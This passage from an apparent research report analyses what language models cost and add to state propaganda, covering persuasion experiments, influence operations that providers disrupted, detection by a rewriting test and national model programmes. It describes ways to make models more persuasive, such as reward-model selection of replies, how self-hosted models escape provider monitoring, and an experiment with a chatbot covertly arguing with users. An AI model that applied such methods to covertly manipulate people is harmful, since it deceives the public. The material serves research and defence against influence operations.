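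The finding that text is a tiny part of the cost holds whether a state rents, adapts or builds a model. If a state spent $5.6 million on its own model to avoid the 5-cent fee per conversation, it would need 112 million conversations to recover the money, even if the model cost nothing to run. At Chen and colleagues' prices, advertising for those conversations would cost about $400 million.

### Better posts, or more of them

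A cost model also leaves out the value of better writing to a propagandist. In the equations, a language model that costs as much as human writers has no value. A propaganda agency might still want it if it wrote better, because, as Musser points out, repeated text and mistranslated idioms often give networks away.

Musser also fixes the number of posts in advance, but an operator may respond to lower costs by posting more. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models that choice. A ruling group gains a fixed benefit from passing the policy it wants, but needs the support of half the public to pass it. The group can pay to shift opinion, and the cost rises faster than the size of the shift. In the last round of the model, it pays only if reaching half costs less than the policy is worth. If the cost grew with the square of the shift, making persuasion four times cheaper would double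 the largest shift worth paying for.

Cheaper persuasion therefore leads to more attempts, so total spending may not fall. But the economic model is theoretical, and its costs cover everything it takes to change people's minds. Writing is a small part of that, so the total might not fall much even if text were free. There is some empirical evidence that operators use language models to increase volume. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that a propaganda site with ties to Russia produced more after it adopted AI tools.

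Some agencies may not want the savings. Musser suggests that a department whose standing depends on the size of its staff has a reason to avoid software that replaces them. The effect of propaganda is also hard to measure, so such a department can easily defend its budget.

### A model built for another purpose

Musser's conclusion about building applies to models that a state trains specifically for influence operations. If a state already has a national model, its propaganda agency pays only to adapt it, run it and check the drafts, so the agency no longer needs to produce hundreds of millions of posts to break even.

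This gives the agency almost free use of a model that no foreign company can monitor or withdraw. The financial benefit is much smaller. If the national model were usable 95% of the time and the best fine-tuned free model 85% of the time, the agency would save about $76,000 over 10 million posts at 2026 prices. That is very little compared with the $56 million cost of a national model, so propaganda savings are unlikely to change a finance ministry's decision about whether to fund one.

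The agency might also be better off using the free model than the national one. If only 70% of the national model's output were usable, choosing it would add about $156,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, however much the government had already spent building it. The agency would then choose the national model only for secrecy, or because it handled a particular language better.

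## Experiments on how capable a model needs to be

Musser's equations leave out the possibility that a usable draft from an expensive model changes more minds than one from a cheap model. Researchers test this with survey experiments. They randomly assign some volunteers to a persuasive text or chat and others to a control group that sees no persuasion on the subject, then ask everyone how much they agree with a political statement. The effect is the difference in agreement between the two groups. Some studies measure the share of people who agree and others average the answers on a 100-point scale, so a "point" is not quite the same in every study.

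### GPT-3 against real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with real covert propaganda in a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults. The researchers took six short articles from Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new ones on each topic. They prompted it with three propaganda articles on other subjects and a sentence or two stating the original article's main point.

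Among people who read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed with an article's main claim, for instance that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's versions. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles did not contain the intended claim. Without them, agreement was 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the original propaganda. Counting every article that contained the intended claim as usable, which is a fairly loose test, 89% of GPT-3's output was usable. In 2022, MosaicML could match GPT-3 for under $500,000.

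With better-written prompts and only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure overstates GPT-3's performance because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles. A propagandist would have to guess which articles were best or pay for a survey.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a test by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not tell tweets written by GPT-3 from human ones. The participants were slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them. In a later experiment, Wack and colleagues compared articles about Ukraine that a Russian-linked site published before and after it adopted AI tools, and found that the later articles were still persuasive.

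### Model size and single messages

Much of the evidence on what a better model would add comes from a group led by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in the spring of 2024. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the largest were probably GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading hosted models at the time, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion. Participants outside the control group read one message of about 200 words on one of ten issues, such as border restrictions or voting rights for convicted criminals.

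A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural log of the parameter count, or 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, so each extra point requires a much larger model than the last. In direct comparisons, Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

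A curve that levels off more sharply fits the data slightly better. It implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would gain only 1.25 points over one with 300 billion. This projection is less certain than the comparison between existing models, because another curve that fits almost as well allows a gain of up to 5 points.

Large models may have little advantage because writing a short argument is easy. The researchers scored each message out of three, with one point each for being legible, keeping to the topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged two points or fewer persuaded nobody. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a statistically significant difference to persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had full marks, so a larger model could not score higher. However, the experiment was not designed to prove that this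 explains why large models had little advantage.

If model size adds so little, the relevant price for single messages is that of a modest model. Alibaba trained Qwen1.5-7B on 4 trillion tokens. If the chips ran at 35% of their top speed and cost $2 an hour each, the final training run would cost about $270,000, or eight days of Project Lakhta's spending in 2017. A state can avoid that cost by downloading the model. In the researchers' pilot study, fine-tuning a similar Meta model on 10,000 public examples made it about as persuasive as Meta's finished version. Fine-tuning on that scale costs tens of dollars in computing.

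### Training a small model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested conversations instead of single messages. Each of 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how researchers set it up.

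Larger models also did better in the British study, but ten times as much training compute added only 1.6 points. The final stages of training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by about 3 points.

| Model | Estimated training computing (Llama-3.1-8B = 1) | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-weight | 1 | About 6 points |
| The same model with a persuasion reward model | 1, plus the reward model | About 9 points |
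| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 51 | 8.6 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 51 | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 280 | 10.5 points |
| Grok 3, test version | 620 | 9.1 points |

The second row shows the effect of further training on a small model. The researchers used 56,283 earlier chats to train a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the other person's opinion. At every turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one to send. This raised Llama's effect by about 3 points, roughly the gain expected from the trend for size if a model used 40 to 80 times as much computing power in training. Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive chats had no significant effect.

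Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that actors with limited computing could use such methods to build highly persuasive systems. That is plausible, but the small model relied on a large one, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, as its reward model. OpenAI hosted the reward model and could in principle have noticed the work and stopped it. A covert operator would have to use an open-weight reward model, which the study did not test. The operator would also need thousands of chats in which changes of opinion were measured. At the $2.39 per chat that Chen and colleagues estimate for Prolific, an online survey platform, 56,283 chats would cost about $135,000.

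The methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Chats with more checkable claims were more persuasive. Models told to argue from information made more of these claims but got more of them wrong. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

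When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, which suggests that false claims were not what persuaded people. A propagandist therefore has little to gain from adding lies, but can accept an error rate that would embarrass a company or a public broadcaster.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support by 20.3 points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had found no such advantage for older Claude models. The comparison favours the chatbots, however, because a chat takes more of a person's time than a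 short video.

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8, though these averages are uncertain by several points. Grok 4 had the weakest result despite a final training run that cost an estimated $490 million. Instructions made as much difference as the choice of model. GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 points when told simply to persuade, but by 11 when told to rely on information.

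Leading models can also persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and includes models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them reduced its lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed.

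An account that posed as a neighbour and sent 300 words within a second would give itself away, so a covert operator would have to give up the models' main advantage, which is sending long messages quickly. Even without it, a model would still match a champion debater for a few cents a conversation. But the experiment included only leading models, so it does not show that a small one could do the same.

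Operators may want people to act rather than agree, and persuading people of a view is not closely linked to getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The chats raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Across 15 combinations of model and type of chat, the effect on opinion was almost unrelated to the effect on signing, with a correlation of 0.05. The approach that changed opinions most produced the fewest extra signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so a model's measured effect on opinion is a poor guide to how well it would mobilise a government's own supporters.

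### The cost per person persuaded

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot can win supporters for $48 to $74 each, assuming a lasting effect of 5 points, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model had an immediate effect of about 13 points on the question about college fees, compared with 20.3 for the newer models. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the $74 estimate would fall to about $47.

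Finding enough willing people is a harder problem. Chen and colleagues showed 8,253 Meta users an advertisement that offered $1 for a chat, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. They estimate that the same advertisement could win about 57,000 supporters if it reached 130 million Americans. At the prices they paid, that would cost about $4.2 million, which is what Project Lakhta spent in about four months of 2017. Prolific is cheaper per supporter, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 supporters.

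Estimates that count only computing leave out the cost of recruiting people to talk to the model. *Tailored Truths* puts the cost of debating everyone in a town of 50,000 at about $50. At the price of Chen and colleagues' Meta campaign for unpaid participants, advertisements to recruit the whole town would cost more than $180,000, even if everyone eventually agreed to talk.

### When a stronger model is worth paying for

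The low cost of text is also a reason to use a better model. An operator who pays $3.68 for each conversation, nearly all of it for advertising, could pay another 37 cents for a model that is 10% more persuasive and still break even. That is more than seven times the 5 cents the model cost in Chen and colleagues' test.

There is some evidence of a gap that large between free and hosted models. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people discussed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with one of two models. Claude Sonnet 5, a hosted model, moved opinion by 0.82 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, moved it by 0.56. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.1, so the real gap could be much smaller. If these estimates are right,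 an operator who lost access to Claude would need about 46% more conversations to get the same result. Restricting access to hosted models could therefore raise an operator's costs more for long conversations than for single posts.

This supports renting a strong model more than building one. If a state spent $56 million to develop a model 10% more persuasive than the best free one, and each conversation brought 37 cents of benefit, it would need about 150 million conversations to recover the money.

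Longer and more complicated tasks might also favour stronger models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models did better in both single-round and three-round persuasion tests, though in artificial environments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a study in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at adjusting its persuasiveness when told to. That weakness would matter more in an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with little supervision. An agent running a false identity for months would have to remember its story and decide when to stay silent, which none of these experiments tested.

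These experiments also don't show how well small models persuade in less common languages, because the main ones were conducted in English, in Britain and the United States. In the single-message study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the weakest models failed largely because they could not reliably write a coherent message arguing the assigned side of an issue. A model that can do this in English may still fail in a language that was rare in its training text. The operator would then need a larger model or more expensive adaptation.

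### Paid participants and people who scroll past

Most of these participants were paid to read a message or take part in a chat. Velez and colleagues tested more ordinary use by recruiting 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive chat at the end, which shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On one policy question, the shifts were 1 point and 21 points, respectively.

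Four in ten people in the first group never encountered basic income in their chats, even though the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week and added features to encourage talk about economics. Those who received the arguments moved by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it. The same two models persuaded people well in direct conversations, so a lack of ability does not explain the small effect. A government trying to influence citizens through its own national chatbot would face the same difficulty.

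Social media users give a post even less attention. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes four advertising campaigns that encouraged people to follow reliable sources of health information. They cost $978 for 28,582 views. Two of the campaigns promoted Those Nerdy Girls and gained it three followers, at $164 per follower. Two of the followers came from the neutral wording and one from the persuasive wording. The result shows how few people do anything after seeing a post, although the ads were not AI-written propaganda and following an account is different from changing one's mind.

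Experts gave Chen and colleagues a median estimate that unskippable video advertisements keep 14% of their survey effect. If written messages kept the same share, the 2.9-point advantage of a model ten times larger would shrink to 0.4 points. A post that people can scroll past would probably keep less of its effect.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the debating and fundraising experiments five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An operator who wants a lasting change may have to reach the same people repeatedly.

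Survey experiments could also underestimate what a large operation achieves. They usually measure the effect of one message or chat, while a network of accounts can repeat a claim for months. They also do not measure campaigns that only aim to distract, for which a weak model is enough.

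## What state-backed operators have been seen to use

The cost figures and experiments suggest that operators would use other people's models, often small ones, and spend most of their money on things other than text. The documented cases mostly fit this prediction, but many operators also use models for work that the cost equations leave out, such as writing reports to their bosses.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

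Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other outlets and made small changes. They then started using an OpenAI model to rewrite the articles, and carelessly published some of their instructions to the model along with the text.

After switching to a language model, DCWeekly published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects, with no clear loss of persuasiveness. The model may not explain all of the extra output, because the operators could have hired people or changed their plans at the same time. It mainly replaced copying and light editing, which were already cheap, so the study does not show how much a troll farm would save on wages. Rewriting probably helped the operators mainly by making stolen articles harder to recognise and easier to slant.

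### CopyCop's downloaded models

The American security company Recorded Future later linked DCWeekly to CopyCop, its name for a larger network of fake news sites. In 2025 the company concluded that CopyCop was using "self-hosted, uncensored" models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family. If that is right, the network had moved from a hosted model to downloaded ones.

One of the most likely candidates was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Meta used about 1.46 million chip-hours to train it, which would cost $2.9 million at $2 an hour, but anyone can download it for free. A model of this size can run on a single gaming graphics card.

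According to the US Treasury, Russian military intelligence helped the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, pay for a server to host AI tools, the rent on the flat that housed the server, and at least 100 websites. The Treasury imposed sanctions on the centre, which Recorded Future links to CopyCop, in December 2024. The Treasury did not publish the amounts, but these are small expenses for an intelligence service.

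Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, studied the French part of the network. They collected 2,646 articles from 84 sites, published between December 2024 and December 2025, and compared them with 2,385 French press articles on similar subjects. The collection is incomplete because some of the sites were already disappearing.

The operators had again left traces of their instructions. The researchers used another language model to search for these traces and found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. In 81 articles the model's output included a claimed identity, often that of an expert with 30 years of experience. Another 42 contained stray English, and 115 contained the model's comments on the task. One article included a ten-point checklist that the model had filled in to assess its own output. The points included condemning President Macron, leaving out the names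 of other media and "Talk About Putin Positively".

About 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, contain leaks. The count is approximate because nobody checked it by hand, but it suggests that the operators published many articles without reading them. Generating all 2,646 articles at a tenth of a cent each would cost $2.65. Paying an editor Musser's midpoint wage to spend ten minutes on each would cost about $2,400. The operators apparently accepted embarrassing mistakes to save the editor's wages.

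### The rewriting test

Icard and colleagues then tested Recorded Future's conclusion about Llama 3. When language models rewrite text, they tend to change machine-written text less than human writing, because machine-written text is already close to what they would write. If a Llama model wrote the CopyCop articles, Llama models should change them less than they change ordinary French journalism.

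The researchers asked seven small models to rewrite both sets of articles, using seven different instructions. They scored each result by counting the single-character edits needed to turn the original into the new version:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

If the longer version has 2,000 characters and the rewrite takes 800 edits, the similarity is 0.6. A score of 1 means the model changed nothing.

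All three of Recorded Future's Llama candidates changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles, as predicted. So did two models that had not been candidates, one from the French company Mistral and another based on it. The difference was largest for Mistral's model. Google's Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more than the press articles, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference.

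This is evidence that the operators used Llama 3 and suggests that they may have used Mistral models too, but it does not identify either for certain. Five of the seven models gave the predicted result, so the test may partly detect machine-written text in general. The two sets of articles also differ in other ways. For example, the share of sentences with quotations is nearly three times as large in the press articles. The researchers tested no large hosted models, so the rewriting test cannot rule those out.

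### A research centre with real researchers

Operators who rent a model leave a fuller record. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, reports that the company banned a group of Russian users who ran a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center.

According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora and India's relations with Latin America. It recruited local people who apparently did not know that they worked for Russians, and much of what it published was these recruits' own research. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

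The Russian operators used ChatGPT to make some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But they mainly used it to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Using a model to write a flattering report saves an operator time, even if the report doesn't help the campaign.

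This operation also had the widest reach of any OpenAI had found. The operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian news outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish news report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's professed supporters from entering the country. The hoax needed very little text, and it worked because it drew on an old dispute and a politician was willing to respond.

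The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time depended more on the model's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got little attention.

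A Chinese content seller charged $15 for an article. At that price, 100 articles would have cost $1,500, so saving money was probably not the main reason to use a model. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who co-wrote the DCWeekly study, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. An Iranian operation would have found this harder a few years earlier. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for hire, but could not identify them or show that a government was paying.

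Another Russian group used ChatGPT only for promotion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the group used it to write social media posts advertising the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed research body in Israel whose index of countries' "sovereignty" favours Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. Copying is even cheaper than using a model, and it lets a fake institute display real scholarship.

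### One person at a radio station

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations whose accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic linked four to Russian, Iranian or Emirati state bodies. The other five were two commercial networks, one by an exiled Iranian opposition movement, and domestic operations in Bangladesh and Kenya. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the Bangladeshi operation, the Kenyan operation or the larger commercial network.

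In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group reportedly founded in 2017. Claude turned the user's talking points into scripts and posts. It also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia and, after the user scored staff members' articles, recommended whom to keep or dismiss. Claude did some of the editorial and personnel work, but the operation still needed the station, its frequency and its local staff.

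Anthropic linked this user to Politology, a remnant of Prigozhin's influence network that Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly took over in 2023. OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was behind the Latin American research centre. If both companies are right, the successors of the St Petersburg troll farm use hosted models from two American firms and still have people do much of the work.

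Four other accounts belonged to people who produced content for Russian state media, including the former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. One user wrote captions and voiceover scripts for live television. Anthropic matched some of Claude's text to published material, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and words read on air. It could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude. Adding a model to a newsroom costs a broadcaster almost nothing, because it already has editors to check the drafts.

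The Iranian accounts belonged to people working in or for three state propaganda institutions. They used Claude to write manuals, plan campaigns and adapt official bulletins into six languages. One institution also ran a "content factory" with dozens of activists and paid to spread its material through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

The Emirati case involved one account holder, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to government officials. This person ran about 300 fake social media accounts, compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered the testimony.

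Operators without state backing worked on a similar scale. One person in Bangladesh generated at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines, and a French advertising agency's network published 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. At a tenth of a cent each, the network's articles would cost about $9 to generate. At that price, the amount of text an operation produces is weak evidence of whether a government is paying for it.

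None of the nine operations used Anthropic's strongest model classes. The operators may not have needed them, or Anthropic's controls on those models may have worked, but the company's evidence does not show which.

### Chinese operators use both kinds of model

The best evidence that a state agency runs open-weight models for covert work comes from a person with links to Chinese law enforcement who also used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how this user asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations", a programme to harass dissidents and discredit foreign politicians. According to one report, 300 operators in the user's province did this work, and other provinces had similar teams.

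The reports described AI as a routine tool for monitoring, translation and writing. They mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on the teams' own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it found online activity, including a rare hashtag, that closely matched other claims in the reports. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

One unit claimed to have published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. At Musser's midpoint, writing that many by hand would cost about $18,000. Paying 300 people the same hourly wage would cost more than that in two days. The actual wages are unknown, but the comparison suggests that replacing every writer of those posts with a language model would save little if the teams kept their other staff.

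Other Chinese operators used an American model, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that used it to write English comments and make cartoons. One group criticised American data centres for raising electricity bills. It probably belonged to a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

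Cost does not explain well why the operators used American models, since good Chinese models were free to download. OpenAI said it could not tell what the reason was. The operators may have preferred ChatGPT's English, or found it easier to open a website than to set up a server. The second explanation would fit Musser's argument that propagandists adopt a tool when it becomes convenient.

Some operators combine models from several companies. A Russian user who wrote articles for African news sites also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic had caught an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

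### Distribution matters more than the model

OpenAI and Anthropic rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. A Category One campaign stays on one platform and within one community. Category Three covers several platforms and communities, and Category Four begins when mainstream media carry the material. Category Five usually means a prominent person has amplified the campaign, and Category Six usually means it has led to a policy response or a risk of violence.

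| Operation | Model | Known staffing | Known output | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop's French sites | Llama 3, perhaps Mistral | Not known | 2,646 articles collected | Not measured | Icard and colleagues |
| Latin American research centre | ChatGPT | Unwitting local researchers | Reports, original research, some fakes | Category Five | OpenAI |
| Iranian false journalists | ChatGPT | Not known; seven identities | Nearly 100 articles | About a dozen outlets | Antoniuk |
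| Burke Institute | ChatGPT, for promotion | Not known | Posts on five platforms | Low Category Three | OpenAI |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | DeepSeek and Qwen, by the user's account | 300 claimed in one province | 50,000 posts claimed by one unit | Fewer than 150 posts widely shared | OpenAI |
| Two Chinese campaigns on US technology | ChatGPT | Not known | Comments and cartoons | Category One | OpenAI |
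| Radio Lengo Songo | Claude | One user, plus station staff | Daily content | Category Four | Anthropic |
| Three Iranian institutions | Claude | Dozens of activists at one | Material in six languages | Category Three | Anthropic |
| Emirati operation | Claude | One account holder | About 300 fake accounts | Category Three | Anthropic |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first Category Five rating OpenAI had given to an operation it disrupted. The scale measures how far a story travels, not how many people it persuades. One politician's reaction can raise the rating even if few voters hear about it.

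The most successful operations used outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic found that real audiences were largest where state radio and television carried the material. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media spread further than posts from fake accounts. The Chinese unit reported that fewer than 150 of its 50,000 posts (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found from the same programme's attacks on a Japanese politician had more than four views.

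Tweets from Rybar, a Russian pro-war media network, allow a more direct comparison. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request, and six accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. The tweets differed, but one model wrote them all from the same instruction, so OpenAI reasonably concluded that the accounts' followings explained most of the difference in views.

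The same user asked ChatGPT to edit and translate sales proposals for campaigns in Africa. The plans included local agents, large events and paid press articles, and the most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone carried them out. The $600,000 is about four times the $152,000 in computing needed to teach a large model a neglected language, yet the planners relied on ChatGPT.

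Operations that use more AI tools have not reliably drawn more attention. OpenAI (2025) describes a Russian operation called Stop News that had started making short videos with several AI tools. Its main X account for African audiences had 172 followers. The operators also made advertisements for Russian businesses, so they may have been a marketing firm with little reason to care about the result once the client had paid.

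### What the companies cannot see

Hosted models appear most often in this record partly because the companies that own them write most of it, and those companies see only their own users. If the Chinese official had polished those reports with DeepSeek instead, OpenAI could not have learned about the 300 operators from them.

The use of open-weight models is usually discovered because operators are careless. Icard and colleagues found CopyCop's instructions because nobody had deleted them from the articles, but they detected no leaks on 34 of the 84 sites. An operator who reads drafts before posting would leave much less evidence, so the documented users of open-weight models are probably more careless than the rest.

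The number of published cases cannot show whether operators use hosted or downloaded models more often, because nobody knows the real detection rate for either kind. Suppose AI companies catch half of the operations that use hosted models, while outsiders identify one in twenty of those that use downloaded models. If 20 operations used each kind, the public record would contain ten cases involving hosted models and one involving a downloaded model.

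The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel cases it found, rather than typical ones. It often closes an account before the operation has built an audience, and it cannot see what happens to text after it leaves Claude, so some operations look weaker than they might have become. Social media companies' removals have a similar effect, because researchers who look later find only the posts that survived.

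Business interests may also affect which cases companies publish. OpenAI's June 2026 report was about foreign attacks on OpenAI and the data centres it needs. The evidence may be sound, but the company had an obvious reason to publicise it. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein, lead author on the 2023 study of automated influence operations, warned against putting too much weight on an earlier OpenAI report, which had found only simple and ineffective campaigns.

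These reports are still valuable because few outsiders can watch an operation while its staff are preparing it. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, makes this case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Each company had seen only part of the Burke Institute operation until OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, which then found related accounts on its own platforms and learned that the operators had tried to place invented research papers on academic sites.

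### No documented model built for propaganda

OpenAI, Anthropic and the French researchers describe no operation that used a model that a state had trained from scratch mainly for propaganda. CopyCop appears to have used models that Meta, and perhaps Mistral, had already released. The Chinese teams reportedly tried DeepSeek and Qwen, which are general-purpose models. In the closest case, Russian military intelligence helped to fund a server for running AI tools.

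This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, because a secret model would be especially hard to identify. Researchers can use the rewriting test only if they can run the suspected model themselves, and no outside company would have records of its use.

Cost makes it less likely that many states have built their own language models. Building a model becomes cheaper than fine-tuning an existing one only at 514 million posts, more than 10,000 times the 50,000 that one Chinese unit claimed.

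## National model programmes

Several countries had a large language model before their governments began paying for one. The South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021, with 204 billion parameters compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. In China, Huawei and its research partners had just built PanGu-α, with 200 billion parameters, and Baidu followed with a model of 260 billion parameters. In June 2022, the Russian company Yandex made a smaller model, YaLM-100B, available for anyone to download. Yandex had trained it on 800 chips for 65 days, or about 1.25 million chip-hours.

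Governments have since begun to support model development too, mostly by lending or subsidising chips. A propaganda agency that can use a national model avoids the cost of building its own, so it matters which models these programmes have produced and how they compare with those anyone can download.

### Eight programmes in late 2026

Where a developer has not published its chip-hours, the table gives an estimate based on the model's size and the amount of training text, using the formula and the $2 price from the earlier cost comparison.

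| Programme | Public money | Computing | Main model | Origin | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: Apertus, 2025 | Computing worth about $12 million | About 6 million chip-hours | 70 billion parameters | From scratch | Level on general language, well behind on knowledge |
| UAE: Falcon 180B, 2023 | Not known | About 7 million chip-hours on older chips | 180 billion | From scratch | Among the best at release |
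| UAE: K2-V2, 2025 | Not known | About 4 million chip-hours (estimate) | 70 billion | From scratch | About 8 to 15 months behind Alibaba's Qwen |
| South Korea: model competition | About $89 million in chips for half a year | About 1,000 chips per team | 102 to 519 billion in early 2026 | From scratch, by rule | Well short of the official target |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | About $1.1 billion for the whole mission | 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects | 105 billion | From scratch | Similar to others of its size, by the developer's tests |
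| Singapore: SEA-LION v4.8, 2026 | About $52 million for a wider programme | 76,160 chip-hours for an earlier 70-billion model | 120 billion | Adapted from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | 14 points above its base on regional languages |
| Russia: GigaChat 3 Ultra, 2025 | Paid for by a state-owned bank | About 2.6 million chip-hours (estimate) | 702 billion, 36 billion used per token | From scratch | Not known |
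| Russia: YandexGPT 5 Pro, 2025 | Paid for by a private company | Not known | About 32 billion | Adapted from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Not known |
| Iran: national platform | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
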